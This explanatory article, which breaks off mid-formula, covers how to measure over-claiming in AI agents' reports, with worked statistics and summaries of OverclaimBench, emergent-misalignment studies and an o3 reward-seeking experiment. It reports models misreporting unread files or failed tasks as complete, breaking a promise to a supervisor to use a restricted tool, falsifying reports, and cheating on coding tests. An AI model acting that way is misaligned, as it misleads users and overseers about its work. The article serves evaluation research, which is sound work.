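# Measuring a difference in over-claiming between two models fine-tuned on contrasting datasets

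## The question and the experiment in outline

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to fit it for a particular kind of work. It can also unintentionally change other habits, such as how the model reports on its own work. An AI system that edits files or searches databases for a user normally finishes with a written summary, and a busy user reads the summary rather than the log. An over-claim is a statement in such a report that the model did or achieved something which the record of its work contradicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar criterion to coding agents.

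A researcher trains one copy of a model on accurate reports and another copy on reports that claim more than the agent did. The researcher wants to know whether the two copies over-claim at different rates on tasks new to both, and whether the over-claiming in the training data caused any difference. Careful counting can establish the rates, but identifying the cause depends on how the researcher built the two datasets, because anything else that differs between them could also have changed the rates.

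### The parts of such an experiment

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which in current models number in the billions. A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and a completion. The training program computes how probable the model makes that completion, token by token, then shifts the parameters a little so that the completion becomes more probable, and moves on to the next batch of examples. The base model is the common starting point of both copies. (Many papers reserve the term for a model that has only learned to predict text. Here the starting model has usually learned to follow instructions as well.)

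Training is partly random. The program shuffles the examples and often gives newly added parameters random starting values. Both depend on a random seed, the number that initializes the random number generator. Training with a different seed produces a somewhat different model, even with the same data and settings.

The same prompt can also yield different answers by chance, because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged. A model that over-claims on a task 40% of the time will look honest in 60% of single tries, so researchers sample several answers to each task.

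An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools and read the results, one call after another, until it stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including tool calls and intermediate results. In the guide's example, an agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", and a program can separately check whether the reservation exists in the database. The agent's final report is the last message of the transcript, so the transcript usually contains both the claim and the evidence against it.

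Comparing the two by hand is slow when there are thousands of reports, so researchers often use a judge, a language model that labels reports according to a written rubric. Judges are fast and can handle free text, but Anthropic warns that their labels vary between runs and need to be calibrated against human graders.

### Why the test needs new tasks

Suppose that in one training example the agent repairs a date-parsing bug and ends its report with "All 14 tests pass," although the log shows that it never ran the test suite. After training, the researcher gives the model the same bug, and it again writes "All 14 tests pass." The model may now tend to report work it has not done, or it may have learned only that this sentence follows this bug. The output would be the same in either case, so this test cannot distinguish between them.

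Suppose the researcher asks the model to translate a 30-page manual. The log shows that it translated 22 pages, but it reports translating all 30. No training report mentioned a manual or pages, so the model cannot have memorised the claim. One such report still proves little, since the base model might have written it too. If the model made such false claims more often than the copy trained on accurate reports, over many unfamiliar tasks, that would be evidence that training had changed its reporting habits.

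### The insecure-code experiment

The design comes from research on emergent misalignment, a different behavior from over-claiming. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues named the effect in a paper they posted in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security vulnerability. Nothing in the data marks the code as flawed.

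The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what to do about boredom. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers, such as proposing that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time on a selection of these questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group. GPT-4o without the insecure-code training almost never did.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a replication of the experiment, points out that Betley's team picked the eight questions behind the 20% rate after seeing results, whereas the 5.9% rate comes from 48 questions fixed in advance. The choice of questions alone changed the headline figure by more than a factor of three. A rate describes a model on a given set of tasks, so a researcher who chooses the tasks after reading the answers has a good deal of control over the rate.

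Misaligned answers after training on insecure code do not yet show that the insecurity caused them. Training on 6,000 code examples of any kind might have damaged the model. Betley's team therefore built two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe:

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
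|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Vulnerable code, no warning | 20% on the eight selected questions |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | None |
| Educational | Vulnerable code, for a stated legitimate purpose | The same vulnerable code | Practically none |

The control results are for GPT-4o on the eight questions and come from *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk Evans gave on work he co-authored. The secure set keeps the requests and changes the code, so its clean result rules out coding data in general as the cause of the damage. The educational set keeps the vulnerable code but changes the request, and models trained on it did not go wrong either, so exposure to vulnerable code is not enough to cause the damage. Betley's team suggested that the changed request makes the difference because it gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing bad code.

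The educational models also show why the choice of test tasks matters. A model trained on the insecure set wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the *Nature* paper. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that educational models write insecure code at similar rates. A test on coding tasks would therefore have shown little difference between the insecure and educational models, while the unrelated questions showed a large one.

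Later researchers have refined these controls. Schreiber and Goldstein measure the effect by subtracting the secure model's score from the insecure model's, because even training on secure code degrades alignment somewhat. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts, settings and seed for a model and its control, and excludes test items that fall within the training domain. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in educational models that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

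An over-claiming experiment follows the logic of the insecure and secure sets but tests for a narrower kind of generalisation. Betley found, surprisingly, that training on one behaviour changed quite different behaviours. Here the researcher trains on over-claiming and measures over-claiming on unfamiliar tasks. Domingues and colleagues treat a rise in a behaviour that the training data directly target as an expected consequence of training, and they report it separately from emergent misalignment. A positive result on over-claiming would therefore show that a taught habit carries over to new work, not that the model had become worse in general.

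### The invented experiment

The worked numbers come from an invented experiment. Nobody has run it, and its rates are planning assumptions.

The experimenter starts from one open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the parameters so that others can train it further. She collects 2,000 agent transcripts and prepares two final reports for each, one that over-claims and one that is accurate. Each arm (a training condition, with all the models trained under it) uses all 2,000 transcripts, one arm with the over-claiming reports and the other with the accurate ones. If the log records that the agent ran nine of twelve checks, the over-claiming report lists twelve checks as run and the accurate report lists nine.

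Whether 2,000 examples are enough is uncertain. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that in the insecure-code work, models trained on only 500 unique examples showed little misalignment, while models trained on 6,000 showed a lot. Those results concern a more distant kind of generalisation, so they are a weak guide. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open-weight models, only two showed the effect consistently.

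Each model then attempts 250 held-out tasks five times each and ends every attempt with a report, which makes 1,250 reports per model. The tasks share no item, template or source with the training data. They fall into 25 families of ten, and the tasks in each family are made from one template, source or scenario. For example, a family could be ten sets of accounts to reconcile, all generated from one template.

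The over-claim rate is the share of reports that contain an over-claim. The experimenter plans for 40% in the arm trained on over-claiming reports (500 of 1,250) and 30% in the arm trained on accurate ones (375 of 1,250). The difference, delta, is then

$$\Delta = \frac{500}{1250} - \frac{375}{1250} = 0.40 - 0.30 = 0.10,$$

or ten percentage points.

The plan assumes a rate of 30% even after training on accurate reports, because it assumes that the base model already over-claims fairly often on tasks of this kind and that 2,000 accurate reports do not eliminate the problem on unfamiliar work. Delta does not show how each dataset changed the base model's rate. If the base model's rate is 30%, the over-claiming data raised it, and if it is 40%, the accurate data lowered it. The experimenter therefore has to test the base model too, preferably along with a neutral fine-tune, which is a model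 given the same amount of training on data that teaches neither habit.

### Four ways the comparison can fail

The experimenter could obtain the planned result, 40% against 30%, for several reasons that have nothing to do with a changed habit on new tasks.

Some test tasks may have leaked into the training data. Suppose 50 of the 250 tasks share templates with the training data, and the two models over-claim on 70% and 20% of them because each reproduces the reports it saw in training. On the other 200 tasks, both models over-claim at 32.5%. The overall rates are then (35 + 65)/250 = 40% and (10 + 65)/250 = 30%, so delta is ten points even though it is zero on the new tasks. Tasks that only resemble the training data cause a milder form of the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance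 from the training data and how misaligned the answer was.

Dropping failed attempts can make two models' over-claiming rates differ even when both over-claim equally often. Suppose each model over-claims in 375 of 1,250 attempts, or 30%, but the one trained on over-claiming reports also breaks down in 312 attempts and leaves no readable report. If the experimenter drops those attempts, its rate rises to 375/938, or 40%. Emergent misalignment studies routinely face this risk because they tend to score only coherent answers. Domingues and colleagues found that the share of coherent answers fell after fine-tuning in all eight of their models, by 26.5 percentage points in one of them.

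There may be too few independent units, in which case the ten points could be luck. If all 1,250 reports per model were independent, the standard error of delta (the typical size of its chance error) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1250} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1250}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points, and a gap of ten points would be hard to put down to chance. But five attempts at one task tend to go the same way, and so do ten tasks from one template. In the extreme case, where all 50 reports from a family agree, each model supplies only 25 independent results. The same formula with 25 in place of 1,250 gives 13.4 points, which is larger than the effect. The truth lies somewhere between, and no number of extra tasks makes up for having trained a single model per arm, since another seed might have given another delta.

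Finally, the two training sets may also differ in length, since over-claiming reports could easily be longer than accurate ones because they list more achievements. Suppose the models learn only this difference in length, so that one makes ten claims per report and the other seven, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false. The chance of at least one false claim is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% in the longer reports and 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30% in the shorter ones. The training data caused this ten-point difference, but through the length of its reports rather than their inaccuracy. More tasks or training runs would only confirm that the difference exists.

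## Deciding what counts as an over-claim

Suppose an agent has to check twelve supplier invoices for tax errors, opens nine, and reports that it checked all twelve. A grader can identify this over-claim from the log alone, without knowing the correct tax on any invoice or guessing at the model's intentions.

The same report could contain other kinds of false statements. The agent might correctly state that it checked nine invoices but miss an error in one of them, which is a wrong answer. It might cite a tax rate that no country charges, a hallucination about the world that a reader can find by looking up tax law. It might call the supplier trustworthy only because the user had said so, which researchers call sycophancy. A lie is harder to establish because a liar believes the opposite of what he says, and a log of tool calls does not record beliefs. Smyth and colleagues, who distinguish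 over-claims from similar behaviours, note that some honesty benchmarks therefore elicit a model's belief first and then press the model to contradict it.

Fine-tuning can change a model's skill as well as its reporting. If the experimenter counted wrong answers as over-claims, a model that had only become worse at arithmetic would seem to have become less honest. A model can also do a task correctly and then report it falsely. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly created four to-do files and then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the directory listing showed 10.

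### Contradicted, unsupported and omitted

An over-claim can concern what the agent did or what it achieved. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of about 6,000 coding-agent sessions recorded by open-source developers. Agents had admitted that each claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. The agent misreported an action in only 13 of them, for example by reporting a change it never made. In 235 (69.3%), it overstated the success of its work, typically by calling a job complete when part was missing. Users probably notice a broken feature more readily than a file the agent never opened, so the true mix may differ. Still, a definition that covered only actions would miss most of the false claims that users catch.

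A claim can also go beyond the record without contradicting it. For example, an agent might edit a file and report that the bug is gone without running anything. The claim may be true, but the record doesn't support it. Yang and colleagues count such unsupported claims together with contradicted ones, and found at least one of either kind in 162 of 435 sampled reports (37.24%). The AI research lab Transluce also counts both in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions.

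For the invented experiment, the experimenter adopts the narrower definition and counts only statements that the log contradicts. She also needs a rule for statements that no log entry directly addresses. Reporting an action or observation ("all 14 tests pass") implies that the agent did what it describes, so a complete log with no test run contradicts the report. If a report instead describes a state ("the bug is gone"), she counts it only if the log contains evidence that it is false.

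Some cases are hard to classify under any rule. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working", although its request for the page had returned only a redirect to the login screen. The link may have been there, but the log shows that the agent had not verified it, so the experimenter counts an over-claim. Transluce also counts it, as a close call. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that installing a package had created a file. The file had been absent before and the installation had succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim as a normal inference, but the team's automatic detector flagged it.

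The choice of definition can change delta as well as the two rates. Suppose 40% of reports in one arm and 30% in the other contain a contradicted statement, and half of the remaining reports in each arm contain an unsupported one. If the definition counts both, the rates become 40 + 30 = 70% and 30 + 35 = 65%, and delta falls from ten points to five. The experimenter therefore fixes the definition before seeing any results and records unsupported claims in a separate column.

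Omissions also need their own column. A report that lists nine invoices and never mentions the other three contains no false statement, but it may mislead a reader who assumes the job is complete. Scorers also find omissions harder to identify, and Transluce reports that its judges had to check the entire transcript to catch them.

### How OverclaimBench measures it

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test suite that compares an agent's report with the record of what it did. In each of its five scenarios, an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. Two scenarios use documents. In one, the agent plans a software team's next period of work from a backlog of 519 files, and in the other it checks 240 mathematical proofs for errors. The other three scenarios use code repositories of 100 to 221 files, which the agent reviews for security problems or readiness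 to release. Each collection fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models in the study, so those agents did not have to skip files for lack of room. The prompt is neutral and asks the agent to state how it scoped its review.

A program then determines which files the agent saw. For each file, it collects the lines that occur in no other file of the scenario, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A file counts as touched when at least one of these lines appears in the output of a tool call, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed it along with others. A file does not count if only its name appears. The program also counts files read by subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts.

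If the agent touched every file, the program labels the run without using a judge model. Otherwise, a judge model reads the agent's final message and saved report, along with the list of files the agent did and did not touch, and chooses one of three labels. In an explicit over-claim, the agent says it read everything. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In an admission, the agent discloses that it did not read everything. Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and warned the user about the unread ones. In an omission, the agent neither claims a full reading nor discloses the gap. GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of 221 code modules and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true but left the reader to assume that it had read them all.

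Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, with 20 runs per model and scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The judge labelled 409 of these incomplete runs as explicit over-claims, 213 as omissions and 152 as admissions. Smyth and colleagues call both explicit over-claims and omissions misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. This report uses a narrower definition and counts only the 409 explicit cases as over-claims, which is 52.8% of the incomplete runs and 35.9% of all runs.

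The rule for a touched file is lenient, so these figures probably undercount false claims of complete reading. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol saw 57% of the lines in the proof collection and reported that it had read all 240 proofs. This run could not count as an over-claim because the model had touched every file.

The suite also measures the quality of the work separately from the honesty of the report. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario. Runs with an explicit over-claim missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs with an admission missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review had gaps.

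### All runs or only the incomplete ones

An over-claim about coverage can occur only when the agent has left something out. It therefore seems natural to divide the over-claims by the number of incomplete runs, as Smyth and colleagues do in their headline figures. The choice of denominator changes how the models compare:

| Model (100 runs each) | Incomplete runs | Explicit over-claims, % of all runs | Explicit over-claims, % of incomplete runs | Omissions, % of all runs | Misleading, % of incomplete runs |
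|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 59.0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 73.6 | 1 | 75.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 9.8 | 54 | 75.6 |

The over-claim rates of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 differ by three points across all runs and by almost 15 points across incomplete runs. Fable 5 left fewer reviews incomplete, so a similar number of over-claims is a larger share of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 seems by far the most honest of the three if one counts only explicit over-claims. If one also counts omissions, it misled the reader in the same share of incomplete runs as Fable 5.

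The choice of denominator can reverse the direction of a result. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues prohibited subagents in some runs and required them in others. Requiring subagents helped Claude Fable 5 finish more reviews, and its explicit over-claims fell from 37% to 18% of all runs. As a share of incomplete runs, however, they rose from 64.9% (37 of 57) to 81.8% (18 of 22). Claude Opus 5's over-claims also fell as a share of all runs, from 21% to 5%, and rose as a share of incomplete runs, from 75.0% to 83.3%. The last figure is 5 of 6 runs, so one different verdict would have turned the rise into a fall.

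Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. A model that has learned to write honest reports about unfinished work might also stop earlier, and then the two models' incomplete runs come from different tasks. Let $f_t$ be the probability that a model leaves task $t$ unfinished, and $r_t$ the probability that it over-claims when it has done so. If over-claims occur only on unfinished work, the rates over all attempts and over unfinished attempts are

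$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\, r_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{unfinished}} = \frac{\sum_t f_t\, r_t}{\sum_t f_t},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. The experimenter wants to compare the models' reporting, which is $r_t$. But $f_t$ appears in both formulas, and in the second it determines how much weight each task gets.

An invented example shows how much this can mislead. Two models each attempt 100 short tasks and 100 long ones. Both over-claim on 20% of their unfinished short tasks and 60% of their unfinished long tasks. They differ only in how many short tasks they finish.

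| Training data | Short tasks unfinished | Over-claims on them | Long tasks unfinished | Over-claims on them | % of all attempts | % of unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-claiming reports | 20 | 4 | 80 | 48 | 52/200 = 26% | 52/100 = 52% |
| Accurate reports | 80 | 16 | 80 | 48 | 64/200 = 32% | 64/160 = 40% |

Among unfinished attempts, the model trained on over-claiming reports has an over-claim rate 12 points higher than the other model's. Among all attempts, its rate is six points lower. Both gaps come from differences in which tasks the models leave unfinished and how many, not from differences in reporting. The first gap arises because short tasks, on which over-claims are rarer, make up half of the other model's unfinished attempts but only a fifth of those by the model trained on over-claiming reports. The second arises because the other model leaves more work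 unfinished, which gives it more chances to over-claim.

Comparing the models separately on short and long tasks would remove the apparent difference in this example, since both over-claim at 20% on short tasks and 60% on long ones. To do this in a real experiment, the experimenter would have to know which features of a task matter, and both models would have to leave enough tasks of each kind unfinished. The rate over all attempts is still useful because it measures how often a user would meet an over-claim on these tasks. But the experimenter can't tell from a change in that rate whether the model's reporting changed or only how often it finishes tasks.

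### Tasks whose failure is fixed in advance

If a task is impossible, $f_t$ equals 1 for both models. When every task is impossible, the two formulas give the same number, and any difference between the models must come from $r_t$. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Each of its 100 tasks pairs a user's request with a prepared record of a tool failure, such as a crashed test runner. The model receives both and writes the reply to the user. It never calls the tool itself, so every model reports on the same failure.

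The tasks cover five kinds of failure, with 20 tasks each: unavailable sources, missing attachments, failed executions, denied permissions and out-of-date data. In each group, four requests are neutral. In the other 16, the user applies pressure, for instance by expecting a particular answer, demanding a choice or asking the model to conceal the failure. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, giving 3,600 responses. Human annotators labelled all of them, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how well two annotators would agree.

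Their main measure, false success, is an unsupported claim that the failed action or the whole task succeeded. Under ordinary instructions to be accurate and helpful, the models made such claims in 22.8% of responses, ranging from 6.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The rate fell to 9.3% when the instructions also forbade unsupported claims and told the models to disclose the limitation. It fell to 0.8% when the models had to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. An experimenter who used that form in her evaluation might find almost no over-claims from either model, and so no difference between them, even if training had changed how often they over-claim without the form.

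The wording of the request mattered too. Zhu and colleagues first tested three of the six models with ordinary instructions. These models made almost no false claims of success on neutral requests, but made them in 85.0% of responses to forced-choice requests. Forced-choice tasks were a fifth of the set, but their share of these models' false successes works out to about three fifths. Each task appears with only one kind of request, so differences between the tasks may also contribute to this gap. Whatever the cause, the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Tasks with rates near zero or 100% are also poor for measuring a difference between two models, because the rate has almost no room to move in one direction.

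This control makes the tests less realistic. The tasks are synthetic and mostly involve a single step, and none covers a job that the agent partly completed. The failure is also obvious, and the model did not cause it. In OverclaimBench, the work was feasible but the agents skipped files anyway, which is closer to the case that worries a user. A model might report a crashed tool honestly and still conceal that it had stopped reading halfway.

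An intermediate design gives the agent working tools but puts an obstacle in its way. Smyth and colleagues describe earlier research in which Guo and colleagues made tasks impossible with broken tools, missing files and decoy sources, and found that some agents concealed the problem and reported success. Each of the 250 held-out tasks in the invented experiment likewise contains an obstacle that no agent can overcome, such as an unreadable bank statement among the accounts to reconcile. Every attempt is therefore incomplete, so the denominator of each model's over-claim rate is all 1,250 of its reports. Some of the earlier difficulty remains, since one model may leave more of the job undone than the other and so have more to conceal. The experimenter can use the log to report how much each model completed alongside its over-claim rate.

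### Feasible tasks as a check

If a test contains only impossible tasks, a model can avoid over-claiming by ending every report with "I could not complete this task", whatever it has done. Zhu and colleagues guard against blanket refusals by also recording whether each response is useful. But their benchmark includes no tasks on which the tool succeeds, so, as they acknowledge, it cannot show whether a stricter reporting policy leads models to deny real successes.

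The risk is particularly relevant to the arm trained on accurate reports. If most of those reports disclose some gap in the work, a model may learn to disclose a gap every time. Suppose it writes in 90% of its reports that it could not finish the task, whether or not it did. On impossible tasks, its over-claim rate could be at most 10%, which would make the training data look successful. On tasks it had finished, 90% of its reports would falsely state that it could not finish.

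The experimenter therefore adds 50 feasible tasks, two to each of the 25 families, that resemble the others but lack the obstacle. On these tasks she counts how often a model completes the work and then denies it. She divides this count by the number of feasible attempts that the log shows to be complete, and keeps it out of delta. This denominator again depends on how often each model finishes, so she chooses easy tasks that both models should almost always complete.

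### Over-claims in ordinary use

Instead of building tasks, evaluators can give both models a sample of ordinary work. Whether this is practical depends on how often over-claims occur in that work. Transluce used a judge to look for "overselling", which it defines as giving a reasonable user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supports. This category is broader than over-claiming because it includes unsupported certainty and errors the agent didn't mention. The judge also marked a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

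| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Mild overselling was common in the SWE-chat developers' sessions and much rarer in Transluce's own, while severe overselling was rare in both. A session counts if it contains even one misleading message, so long sessions have more opportunities to count than short ones. Transluce also warns that comparisons between models are unreliable, because developers used different models for different tasks.

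Ordinary tasks would yield too few severe over-claims if only those were counted. In 1,250 sessions, a rate of 1.8% would produce about 22 severe cases, and a rate of 0.1% would produce about one. Even if training doubled the 1.8% rate, delta would be only 1.8 points, which takes many more tasks to detect than a difference of 10 points. Counting every over-claim, mild or severe, makes the outcome more frequent, but the rate could still be low if the tasks were easy to finish and check.

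Researchers therefore tend to choose tasks that are likely to lead models to over-claim. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), suggests that he sees overselling more often than typical users because he gives agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Smyth and colleagues enlarged their file collections and scattered the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

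The experimenter can avoid a similar bias by tuning task difficulty on the base model alone, before she trains either arm. She aims for tasks on which the base model over-claims sometimes but not always, so that training could move the rate in either direction. The resulting rates of 40% and 30% would apply to demanding tasks that contain an obstacle. On everyday tasks both rates would probably be lower, and the gap between them could be much smaller than ten points.

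## Defining the difference between the two models

Each model over-claims on a given task with some probability. Let $p^{O}_t$ be this probability on task $t$ for the model trained on over-claiming reports, and $p^{A}_t$ the probability for the model trained on accurate ones. Delta is the average difference over the $T$ tasks:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p^{O}_t - p^{A}_t\right).$$

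The experimenter cannot observe these probabilities, so each is estimated from five attempts. If the first model over-claims in three of its five attempts to reconcile a set of accounts and the second does so in one of its five, that task contributes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The estimate from a single task is very rough, but much of the error averages out over 250 tasks.

When both models make five attempts at every task, the average of the per-task differences equals the difference between the overall rates, 500/1,250 − 375/1,250. If some attempts are unusable, the two can differ, because a task with five usable reports from one model and two from the other counts for more in the first model's overall rate than in the second's. The formula avoids this by taking the difference on each task before averaging.

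### Which tasks, which weights, which models

If the experimenter cares only about these 250 tasks and these two models, chance error comes only from the randomness of individual attempts, and more attempts per task would shrink it towards zero. Usually, though, she wants to generalize to a wider population, such as office and coding tasks that contain an obstacle. Her 250 tasks are then a sample, and a different sample would give a different delta. She also wrote the tasks herself instead of drawing them at random, so whether they represent that population is partly a matter of judgement.

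The formula weights every task equally. Because each of the 25 families has ten tasks, weighting every family equally would give the same result. Suppose instead that one family had 130 tasks and the other 24 had five each. If delta were 25 points in the large family and zero in the others, the average over tasks would be (130 × 25)/250 = 13 points, but the average over families would be 25/25 = 1 point.

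Domingues and colleagues use both kinds of weighting in EMERGE, their benchmark for emergent misalignment. Within each of its eight behaviours, every test item counts equally, because otherwise the noisy rates from small subsets would count as much as the rates from large ones. The eight behaviours also count equally, so a behaviour does not lose influence when the filter for training topics removes many of its items. Equal weight per family suits a question about new scenarios, since each family is one scenario. The experimenter avoids the choice by keeping her families the same size.

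The formula also compares two particular models. A company choosing between two finished models needs only that comparison. A claim about the datasets concerns the average over all the models that each training recipe could produce:

$$\Delta_{\text{recipe}} = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[R_{O,s}\right] - \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[R_{A,s}\right],$$

where $R_{O,s}$ and $R_{A,s}$ are the over-claim rates of models trained with random seed $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over seeds. One model per arm gives a single draw from each side of this difference.

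### A measured gap between two copies of o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used a difference of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to measure whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The team therefore gave models false beliefs under which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

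They did so by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers written as though an invented fact were true. In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer for-loops. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party, the gap is

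$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where the subscripts show whether each party prefers $f$ or its alternative. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The team added the opposing party after a simpler design failed. In that design, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the shift did not reveal whom it was trying to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the documents might simply make the model think of comprehensions more often. In the final design, both copies are fine-tuned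 on documents about both styles, so this effect should largely cancel.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. The team fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three coding-style features and two directions, for a total of 144. They ran each model on 14 coding evaluations, with about 300 samples per evaluation. Each gap for one pair of parties on one evaluation uses about 1,800 samples from six models.

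Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000, to three decimals, for all three. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. Not every evaluation followed the average, and on coding tasks that contain an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap over users had grown was only 0.171.

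The team then compared two copies of the model on honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded task completion at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other copy's documents these roles were reversed. In the test, an agent can finish a coding task only with a restricted tool, and it gets access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of attempts after learning that the grader rewards completion and in 9% after learning that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. At the early checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Each rate comes from about 300 samples. In a second test, which gives the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

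To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps pointed to the party it was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points on comprehensions. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and training moved it towards users. The explanation is plausible, but a researcher who did not know which party the model was trained to please would have misread those results.

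Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provided an independent check. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points before the training and 86 after for gpt-oss-120b, and 2 before and 15 after for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They revised the documents and the training recipe many times before the results became reliable, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the method had failed. The o3 trend comes from a single reinforcement-learning run and mostly from short, simple programming tasks. One party's documents might be more believable than the other's, although the researchers matched their length closely. Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not compare the models on a broad set of unrelated prompts before and after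 fine-tuning.

Each rate also comes from a single fine-tuned model. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. Any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so they treat this spread as a lower bound on the variation between runs. A four-point spread is negligible compared with a 78-point gap, but less so compared with a 16-point gap.

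The over-claiming experiment has a similar structure to the o3 study, but the training documents differ. Those in the o3 study describe what other parties want and never show a model acting on it, so the gap reflects a disposition that the starting model already had. Over-claiming reports demonstrate the behaviour, so delta measures what the model learned from the training data.

### Three scales for the same difference

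In percentage points, the late o3 gap is 78/16 ≈ 4.9 times the early one. That ratio depends on the scale. For a rate that moves from $r$ to $r'$, three common measures of the change are

$$r' - r, \qquad \ln\frac{r'}{1-r'} - \ln\frac{r}{1-r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

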